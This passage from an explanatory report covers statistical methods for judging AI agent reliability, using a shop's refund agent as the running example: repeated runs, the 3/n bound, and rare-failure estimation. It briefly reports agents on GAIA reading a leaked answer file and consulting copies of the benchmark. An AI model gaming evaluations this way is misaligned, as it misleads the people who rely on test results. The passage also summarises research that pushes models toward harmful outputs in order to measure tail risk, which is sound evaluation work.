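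Early divergence doesn't always change the outcome. The model DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym scaffold, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In five attempts, it would never solve about 47% of the tasks, always solve about 16%, and solve the remaining 37% only some of the time. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. So most of the variation in success on a benchmark like this may come from differences between tasks, but a sizeable part comes from chance.

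All three models had downloadable weights, and the best agent solved only 64% of the tasks. Newer models can be steadier. In *APIFlow-Bench*, the leading group lost only 1.8 to 3.8 points between pass^1 and pass^5.

Comparing only the overall scores from repeated runs of a benchmark can miss unstable results on individual tasks, because variations on different tasks cancel out. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range coding model five times, and its score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Yet of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on 16. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score of any model but the least steady results on individual tasks.

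### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version of a coding agent is better than the old one. It runs each version n times on the whole benchmark and compares the average scores. Bjarnason and colleagues give the usual formula for the number of runs:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score from run to run, and Δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm, in which two equally good versions appear to differ, to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ.

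The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points. To detect a difference of 2 points, the team needs 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8, rounded up to nine runs of each version. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that makes 9,000 attempts. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each version, and a 5-point difference takes two. This assumes the standard deviation is known. If the team has to estimate it from the same runs, it needs about ten runs of each version to detect the 2-point difference.

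With only one run of each, two equally good agents would score at least 2 points apart about 35% of the time. A reported 2-point gain on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of improvement if it is based on single runs.

These numbers depend on the size of the benchmark. With only 50 tasks of the same kind, σ would be √10 times as large, about 4.7 points, and the team would need about 88 runs of each version. The total number of attempts would stay almost the same, so a small benchmark saves no work in this kind of comparison.

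### More runs or more tasks

Repeating a benchmark often enough will show almost exactly how well an agent does on its tasks, but the shop wants to know how the agent will do on requests that aren't in the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two quantities in its 2026 statistical guidance. NIST's *New Report* describes *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is always more uncertain, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score.

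Milletarì and Kundu show how the two sources of error combine. If a team runs M randomly chosen tasks N times each, the variance of the average score, as an estimate of performance on all such tasks, is

(V_tasks + V_runs / N) / M

V_tasks measures how much the success probability p differs from task to task, and V_runs is the average of p(1 − p), the chance variation within a task. Running each task more times reduces only the V_runs term, while adding tasks reduces both terms.

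The published figures for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym imply that the variance between tasks (V_tasks) and the variance between runs on the same task (V_runs) are both about 0.11. The standard error of the agent's score is 1.5 points after one run and 0.5 after ten if the score is used to estimate performance on the benchmark's 500 tasks. If it is used to estimate performance on similar tasks in general, the standard error is 2.1 points after one run and 1.6 after ten, and further runs cannot reduce it below about 1.5.

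A common mistake is to treat repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, this gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3. A supplier who reports "400 test runs" may therefore have much weaker evidence than 400 separate tasks would provide.

So a shop that has the budget for 1,000 runs and wants its overall success rate should use 1,000 different conversations once each. With the variances above, the standard error would be 1.5 points, compared with 3.5 for 100 conversations run ten times each. But the shop can't measure consistency if it runs each conversation only once. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raises this objection to another NIST document, which presented the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.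 The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because the variation within each task shows whether failures are systematic or random. A shop can estimate its success rate and also measure consistency by running most conversations once and a random subset of perhaps 100 five times each.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the team should compare them task by task, as Jarmak also recommends. A hard task lowers both agents' scores, so taking the difference on each task cancels much of the variation between tasks. The trained Qwen model scored 62.7% on booking tasks, against 53.4% for the original. If the two models had been tested on separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the 9.3-point gap would have been about 4.8 points, and the gap could have been due to chance. Comparing them task by task gave a standard error of 1.1 points, which leaves little doubt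 that the trained model was better.

Running an agent more times or on more tasks will not show how its model performs in a different scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 benchmarks and estimated how well each would reproduce its ranking under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The values were between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, with model and scaffold fixed. They were between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of models regardless of scaffold, and adding any number of similar tasks would have raised these by at most about 0.10. Nine of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds each, so the exact values for models are uncertain.

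*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much scores can depend on the scaffold. It uses a corrected version of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research from its code and data. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, but 51.3% in the CORE-Agent scaffold, where Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them. Buyers of a finished agent can therefore use a ranking of finished agents, but anyone who plans to put a model into their own scaffold has to test that combination themselves.

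### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating identical tasks covers only part of what an operator needs to know. The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues took its broader approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. It measures four dimensions:

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
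| | Trajectory (two measures) | 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs, in the mix of actions or in their order |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Faults, changed environment, rewording | Accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
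| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance and harm | 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions, using the Brier score for predictability. It leaves out safety because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score has some of the same weakness. It assigns a severity of 0.25 to a minor violation and 1 to a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%.

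The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 165 questions of GAIA's validation set and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the 24 with known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each instruction. In some further runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, for example by timing out or rejecting a login. In others, they changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

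#### Consistency

Outcome consistency equals 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With five runs, a task with four successes scores 0.36 and one with three scores 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all models. The 15 agents on the study's public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, score between 0.55 and 0.87. The most accurate agent solves 80.0% of its tasks and has a consistency of 0.85, so between 16% and 23% of its tasks had mixed results.

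This measure is not very informative on its own, because it counts consistent failure as much as consistent success. The least accurate agent on the dashboard solves only 16.7% of its tasks, yet its consistency is 0.80. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with an even chance on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average, because five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure. These scores are therefore comparable only between agents with the same number of runs per task.

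The study's preprint calculated consistency with a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, even one where the agent succeeded in four of five runs. The researchers have corrected the formula, so the preprint's consistency figures no longer apply.

The agents' trajectories contained similar kinds of actions from run to run but in varying order, a pattern the study calls "what but not when". The varying order makes an agent harder to audit, but variety may be an advantage in open-ended work such as brainstorming, where Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving the measure out. The agents' use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA, so an operator who budgets from one run may misjudge the cost of the next.

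#### Rewording and faults

The dashboard shows that most agents coped better with failing tools than with paraphrased instructions. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did so when the instructions were reworded. The most accurate agent kept 90% of its accuracy under rewording. At that rate, an agent that solves 80% of tasks as originally written would solve 72% of the reworded versions.

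The measure compares averages, so it can miss changes in individual tasks. If a new wording breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others, the score is still a perfect 1. For the refund agent, the team should compare results for each request and read the conversations where the payment differed even though only the wording of the request had changed.

The good results for faults depend on how mild the faults were. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only some of the changes an agent may meet. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) used more than 200,000 runs to compare ordinary tasks with versions that had hazards added to the environment. The five strongest models fell from 92.9% on the ordinary tasks to 46.3% with hazards. Repeated attempts did not make up the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the ordinary tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous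 versions in at least one of four attempts. Most of the loss came from tasks the models no longer solved on any attempt, so a team that only repeats its ordinary tests would not discover the problem.

Teams also have to decide whether a technical failure counts against the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) discards runs in which, for instance, the account ran out of credit or the sandbox stopped working, so that the result reflects the agent alone. That makes sense for comparing agents, but the team testing the shop's claim about refund requests should keep such runs, since a payment that goes wrong because a tool timed out is still a failure.

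#### Knowing when it will fail

An agent that recognises its own likely failures can pass those cases to a person. This requires both calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* means that the agent's reported confidence matches its results, so it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* means that it reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the failures.

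Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated, and in some of the newest models it has worsened. Discrimination scores on the dashboard range from 0.54 to 0.75, and guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent has one of the two lowest scores, 0.54. If the shop sent its staff the 20% of requests that such an agent was least confident about, they would see little more than 20% of the failures.

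Good calibration on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Nadgir and colleagues applied the same measures to five OpenAI models on their corrected CORE-Bench. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence fell when their commands produced error messages, although these errors were unrelated to whether they eventually solved the task. For all five models, reported confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. A shop that wants to route refunds by confidence therefore has to check the agent's confidence against graded results from the shop's own conversations.

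#### Newer models and limits of the study

In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton University reports that the newly added models continued the general trend of accuracy rising faster than reliability. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The dashboard has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

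The update also fixed leaks in the GAIA tests. The correct answers had been in a file that agents could open, and many agents had gone straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up an answer may find it every time, so such leaks can distort measures of consistency as well as accuracy.

Besides its narrow choice of benchmarks and scaffolds, the study relies partly on judgement to select and weight its measures. It has only 26 airline tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by almost 4 points. The researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, and they warn that agents may be less reliable at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy. This is less of a concern for consistency, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much at temperature 0. But their results also show that temperature can affect how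 many tasks an agent solves. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0. A team should therefore test its agent at the temperature it will use in the shop.

### Whether better models make these measures redundant

One objection to this approach is that agents will become reliable as they become more capable. An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always states full confidence. If models keep improving, teams could just measure accuracy and wait for it to rise.

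Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect agent but call it "practically vacuous" today. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and developers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. When an agent's accuracy is less than perfect, the score alone doesn't show whether it fails on the same tasks every time or unpredictably.

The objection gains strength even before accuracy reaches 100%, because a high average leaves less room for inconsistency. At 80% accuracy, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33%, if every task has the same 80% chance of success, to 80%, if each task always succeeds or always fails. At 99% accuracy, it must be between 95% and 99%. Knowing that accuracy is 99% is therefore almost enough for a task repeated five times, but not for one repeated a hundred times, because pass^100 could be anywhere from 37% to 99%.

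The evidence on whether more capable models are more consistent is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. In *APIFlow-Bench*, the smaller models' scores fell most when they had to succeed on all five attempts at a task instead of one. GPT-5.4 mini dropped 26.3 points, compared with less than 4 for the leading group. Nadgir and colleagues also found that the more accurate of their five agents were more consistent. However, Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Their measure also gives credit for consistent failure, while pass^5 counts only consistent success, and this may explain part of the disagreement.

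Even among the strongest recent models, the more accurate one can be less consistent. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved more tasks at least once (47 against 36), but GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks in all five runs (15 against 9). On these results, a company that can check several attempts and keep the best would choose Claude Opus 5.5, while one that has to rely on a single attempt at a recurring task might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

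Greater capability has done even less to make the other measures unnecessary. The agents that reproduced research with 93% success could barely distinguish their correct results from their incorrect ones, and the strongest models lost about half their success rate when hazards appeared. Even a near-perfect accuracy score under ordinary test conditions would have revealed neither weakness.

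## Bounding failures too rare to appear in tests

The strict half of the refund claim sets a limit of 1 misdirected payment in 1,000. An agent that fails at exactly that rate has a 61% chance of handling 500 requests without misdirecting any, so 500 clean runs can't support the claim. The shop needs to know how many clean runs would, and whether there is a shortcut if it can't run that many.

### The 3/n rule

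An agent that fails with probability p on each independent run gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the shop rules out every failure rate at which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

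p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) give the example of a system that survives 4,602 demands, which supports 99% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

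| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure | Failures at that rate, with 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 100 a day |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 10 a day |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 1 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.75 million | 1 every 100 days |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 3,000 clean runs, the agent may be almost perfect, or it may fail nearly once in 1,000 tasks. An operator running 10,000 tasks a day could still see nearly ten failures a day.

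A report of no failures means little without the number of runs. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write that "zero is not a rate". They cite the GPT-6 Astra system card, which reports one kind of misbehaviour in 0.0% of samples. They also cite a study that found no misbehaviour of a certain kind in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the 3/n rule, the true rate in that study could be as high as 0.11%.

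If the shop sees one failure, it has to rule out the rates at which one failure or none would be too lucky. The equation becomes

(1 − p)^n + n · p · (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

and its solution is p ≈ 4.74/n. The shop then needs about 4,750 runs instead of 3,000 to support the same limit.

The shop has to fix the number of runs and the number of permitted failures before it starts. If it started with 3,000 runs and added 1,750 when one of them failed, an agent that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 would get a second chance and pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developers respond to a failure by changing the agent, the count goes back to zero.

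Good agents often fail the shortest test, which allows no failures. An agent that misdirects 1 payment in 2,000 has half the failure rate the limit allows, yet it has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs. Even an agent with a tenth of the allowed rate has a 26% chance. Unless the shop expects its agent to do much better than the limit, it should plan a longer test that permits a few failures.

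### What the runs must be like

The rule holds only if the runs are independent, the requests come from the same mix as in real use, the agent stays the same, and the grader recognises every failure. An imperfect grader is the easiest problem to allow for. If it catches 80% of failures, a test that detects no failures limits only the rate of detectable failures, so the shop needs 3,750 runs instead of 3,000 to get the same limit on all failures.

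A mix that omits a type of request can't be corrected this way, and even a random sample can miss a type by chance. If the agent always fails on a type that makes up 0.1% of real use, 3,000 random requests have a 5% chance of including none of that type, which is the risk of error at 95% confidence.

Repeated runs of one task are not independent, because they tend to succeed or fail together. The within-task correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if the result of one run gives no clue to the result of another run of that task, and 1 if all runs of a task end the same way. With m runs per task, N runs carry roughly as much information as

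N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. This number is the *effective sample size*. For 300 tasks run ten times each, with ρ at 0.5, it is 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. The coding agent DeepSWE-preview had about equal variance between tasks and between runs of the same task, which amounts to the same thing. Further repetition would hardly help, since the effective size for 300 tasks can't exceed 600 at this correlation.

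Suppose an agent fails half the time on a few tasks and never on the others. Running each test task ten times will almost certainly expose any unreliable ones in the test. But if 300 tasks pass every run, that shows only that fewer than 1% of all tasks are unreliable, so the agent's overall failure rate could still be almost 0.5%.

The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide when a test has no failures. A team also can't estimate ρ from such a test, because every run ended the same way, so it has to borrow a value from tasks on which the agent sometimes fails. Even with 3,000 different requests, the team should spread the runs over several days, because a fault at the model's supplier could affect a whole day's results.

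### How far direct testing can go

Engineers had a similar argument in the early 1990s about software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers running ten copies day and night would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

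These times depend on how often the system has to act as well as on how rarely it may fail. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so it may fail on fewer than 3 in 10^15 inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with the same overall target but only one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. They warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. They set aside systems that act this rarely because their subject was software that has to react in real time.

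That warning matters more for agents than the running time does. A shop can run hundreds of copies of its agent at once, but somebody has to grade the conversations. At three minutes each, grading 3,000 conversations takes one person 150 hours, and grading 3 million takes 150,000 hours, or about 75 working years. A shop with 10,000 requests a day would also need 300 days to collect 3 million real requests, and most agents change within that time.

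A different way to look at a clean test is to ask how long the good luck should last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a *prior*, a belief about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. They began with an observer who considers all failure rates equally plausible. After a period t₀ without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive a further period t is

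t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has only even odds of running that long again without a failure. In the shop's case, 3,000 clean test requests give even odds that the next 3,000, about seven hours of work for the agent, will also be clean. The probability of a first full day without a misdirected payment is 3,000/13,000, or 23%. The same prior yields the bounds 3/n and 4.74/n, so the choice between Bayesian and conventional statistics makes little difference here.

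Observers can reach stronger conclusions if they start with a stronger belief, but then most of the conclusion comes from the belief. In an example by Littlewood and Strigini, engineers have tested a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and want to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. One prior belief that leads to this conclusion gives the system a 46% chance before the test, and the test raises it to 50%.

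A developer's good record rarely justifies such a strong prior. If all ten earlier products met their reliability targets, and an observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is 11/12. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity.

Bishop and colleagues later found, more encouragingly, that a short test can rule out disastrous versions of a system that people already have good reason to trust. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands but can say nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, that 1% is the chance that the system always fails, so a cautious operator has to assume a failure probability of about 1 in 95 for the next demand. After only 50 clean demands, that worst-case figure improves to about 1 in 1,750, because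 a system that usually fails would have failed at least one of them. Further testing can't bring it below 1 in 2,000, since the expert expressed no belief about lower rates. The expert's initial confidence has to come from evidence other than the short test.

In *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), the computer scientist John Rushby writes that random testing can in practice measure failure rates only down to about 1 in 10,000, and only if testers select cases with exactly the probabilities they have in real operation. At 95% confidence, this limit corresponds to about 30,000 runs without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power barred engineers from assuming a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

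When engineers can't show that a component is as reliable as they want, they can check whether the whole system would be safe with a less reliable one. The software protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts couldn't agree that the evidence justified this figure, according to Bishop and colleagues. The engineers then reviewed the safety of the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Later testing supported the weaker figure with high confidence. Similarly, a shop that requires staff approval for large refunds could accept a higher error rate from its AI agent.

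Readers have sometimes taken Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 argument to set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejects this reading: "claiming that the same limits apply to all systems would be absurd". They still maintain that some requirements lie beyond what anyone can establish before use. But by then faster and cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, and in such tests the main doubt may be whether the test software and the grader are trustworthy.

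Whether testing can bound an agent's failures therefore depends mostly on how low a failure rate it has to show. For the lesser errors in the refund claim, limited to 1 in 50, the shop needs 150 runs with no failures, or 500 with at most four. For misdirected payments it needs 3,000 runs, which is a lot of work but feasible for an ordinary company. Almost no one who has to grade whole conversations could do enough runs to show a limit of one in a million. The same arithmetic applies to the miles that automated cars have to drive.

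### Multiplying the success rates of steps

Because whole runs are expensive, people sometimes calculate an agent's reliability from its individual steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, this calculation gives it a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. This shows why small error rates matter in long tasks, but using it to predict how often runs succeed assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent and that any mistake ruins the run.

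It is doubtful that every mistake an agent makes ruins its run, or that its mistakes are independent. An agent that looks up the wrong order may notice and look again. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only 1 step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and about 90% of its 100-step runs succeed. Mistakes may also cluster in difficult runs. An agent that gets 10% of steps wrong in a tenth of its runs, and none wrong in the others, still gets 99% of steps right on average, and about 90% of its 100-step runs succeed.

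Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also make an agent look too reliable. Checking each step separately could miss the failure in the τ-bench run where one valid exchange ruled out the other. Littlewood and Strigini raised a related objection to calculating a program's reliability from its parts, which is that the model of how the parts fit together usually comes from the design and so omits what the designer didn't foresee. Agents choose their own steps, so their designers have even more to foresee.

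The method doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to bound rare failures either. To keep the failure rate of a ten-step run below 1 in 1,000, each step can fail at most about once in 10,000 tries. Showing this takes 30,000 steps without a failure, the same number as in 3,000 whole runs. The shop gains only if testing steps separately takes fewer resources, and it must then show that the steps behave the same way within a run.

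Multiplying the failure rates of several agents that check each other is just as risky. Rushby describes an old proposal to run three separately written programs and let them vote. If each failed independently once in 1,000 times, all three would fail together once in a billion times. Experiments and theory both showed that such programs tend to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two agents built on the same model would probably have even more failures in common.

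### Looking for failures and reweighting them

A more promising approach is to test more often where failures are likely, then correct for the oversampling. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes drawing cases from a distribution q that favours the behaviour of interest and weighting each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the case's probability in real use and q(x) is its probability under q. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of cases drawn, estimates the real failure rate.

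Suppose two customers share a name in 1% of requests, and the refund agent misdirects 5% of those payments and no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain one or two failures on average, too few for a useful estimate. If the shop instead ran 1,500 requests with shared names, it would see about 75 failures and could place the overall rate between 0.04% and 0.06%.

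The second estimate is so precise only because the example assumes that other requests never go wrong. If the shop split 3,000 runs equally between shared names and everything else, and saw no failures, it would have only 1,500 runs for the other 99% of requests. Its upper bound on the failure rate would be almost 0.2%, twice what 3,000 random requests would give. Reweighting helps a team measure failures it knows how to find, but doesn't help it rule out failures that nobody has thought of.

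Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used an algorithm that learned which versions of templated arithmetic problems each model tended to get wrong and tested those more often. This needed up to 156 times fewer runs than testing all versions equally. The search was manageable because the templates defined every possible problem in advance, but there is no equivalent list of every message a customer might send.

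Other researchers keep the input fixed and make the model itself more likely to fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this with five language models and 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for only 1.6% of the questions, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. To estimate such small probabilities from fewer answers, they shifted the model's internal activity towards harmful answers, sampled from this altered model, and weighted each answer by how probable it was under the original. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

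An estimate that is accurate for one wording of a request may be badly wrong for another. In one case, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A shop would therefore have to make these estimates for a representative sample of requests, not just for a few it wrote itself.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further by retraining the model's weights to make a chosen event more common. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In their most easily checked setting, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even with training included. But they used fixed inputs and small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

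Long runs make the weights unstable. The weight of an output is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the original model assigns each of 1,000 tokens 1.01 times the probability that the altered model does, the output's weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. One such output can dominate the estimate, and an agent's trajectory may contain many thousands of tokens.

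The approach also assumes that the altered model fails in all the ways the original does. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) describes a related method that mixes a model with a less safe one, counts failures where they are common, and extrapolates to the original. As a reader noted in a comment on the post, if the less safe model insults people only by calling them "numbskull", mixing in more of it will never make "buffoon" more common, so the forecast will miss any "buffoon" insults from the original.

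Reichherzer and colleagues found this problem in practice. They studied versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write more secure code, and reversed the effect of the training until insecure code became common. They then used about 1,000 graded outputs from the altered model to estimate the original failure rate in two ways, by reweighting and by extending a line. Extending a line gave estimates within a factor of three of the directly measured rate for 37 of 41 targets. Reweighting worked well on short expressions, which can fail in only one way. On one longer task, none of the programs that had failed in direct sampling appeared among the altered model's failures, and the reweighted estimate was about 75 times too low.

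The line depends on its own assumption that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps changing at the same pace all the way back to the original model. Both estimates also require the probabilities that the models assign to each token, which a shop that rents its model from a supplier usually doesn't have. The shop can't alter the model's internal activity either, but it can still change which requests it tests, as in the example of the shared names.

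### Forecasting from near misses

The last shortcut uses test cases in which the model nearly failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would elicit some unwanted behaviour from the model. They then used the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

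If P is the probability that a query produces the behaviour, the query's score is −ln(−ln P). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln P has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the line holds, −ln P will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, and the worst query in 100,000 will have a probability of about 2%.

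Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is good for such a long extrapolation but coarse for a reliability claim, because a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

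Most of these experiments measured how probable one fixed harmful sentence was, because sampling thousands of answers to each query would have taken too much computation. Others used multiple-choice questions about what a model would do. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of a harmful answer in any wording, and could reliably predict the worst risk among queries they had held back. Their test was easier, however, because they divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random and used 30% of them to predict the rest. Most of the held-back queries were therefore rewordings of questions that had also been used for the forecast.

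The method did worse on messages from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested it on prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats. They forecast the highest probability, on any prompt, that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050.

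Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to the assumptions that the highest scores stay on the line far beyond the test and that the test includes the kinds of input that will turn out to be riskiest. If one message in 50,000 belongs to a dangerous kind that the test lacks, the line describes only the others. Drawing the line better can't correct this if the common messages carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest training the model until its risks become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

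None of these studies tested such forecasts on language-model agents that use tools over many steps. The refund shop would need a measure of near misses, such as how often the agent opens the wrong customer's record before correcting itself. It could then investigate the requests that score highest. But to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, it would first have to show that near misses predict misdirected payments, which would require enough misdirected payments to compare them with.

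## Evidence that does not come from tests

An ordinary shop can't show by testing that its refund agent misdirects fewer than one payment in a million. But it may not need such a low rate if no single mistake can cost it much. It can also prove properties of the software around the model, keep a record of the agent's work, and let outsiders examine its reasons for trusting the agent.

### Limits on what the agent can do

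Suppose the refund tool refuses to pay more than $100 in total on any order and passes larger refunds to staff. The shop handles 10,000 requests a day, each about one order, and 3,000 test runs without a misdirected payment have put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the error rate. With the cap, the average loss is then at most ten errors of $100, or $1,000 a day. If the shop also sold $5,000 cameras and had no cap, the same test result would allow for average losses of up to $50,000 a day.

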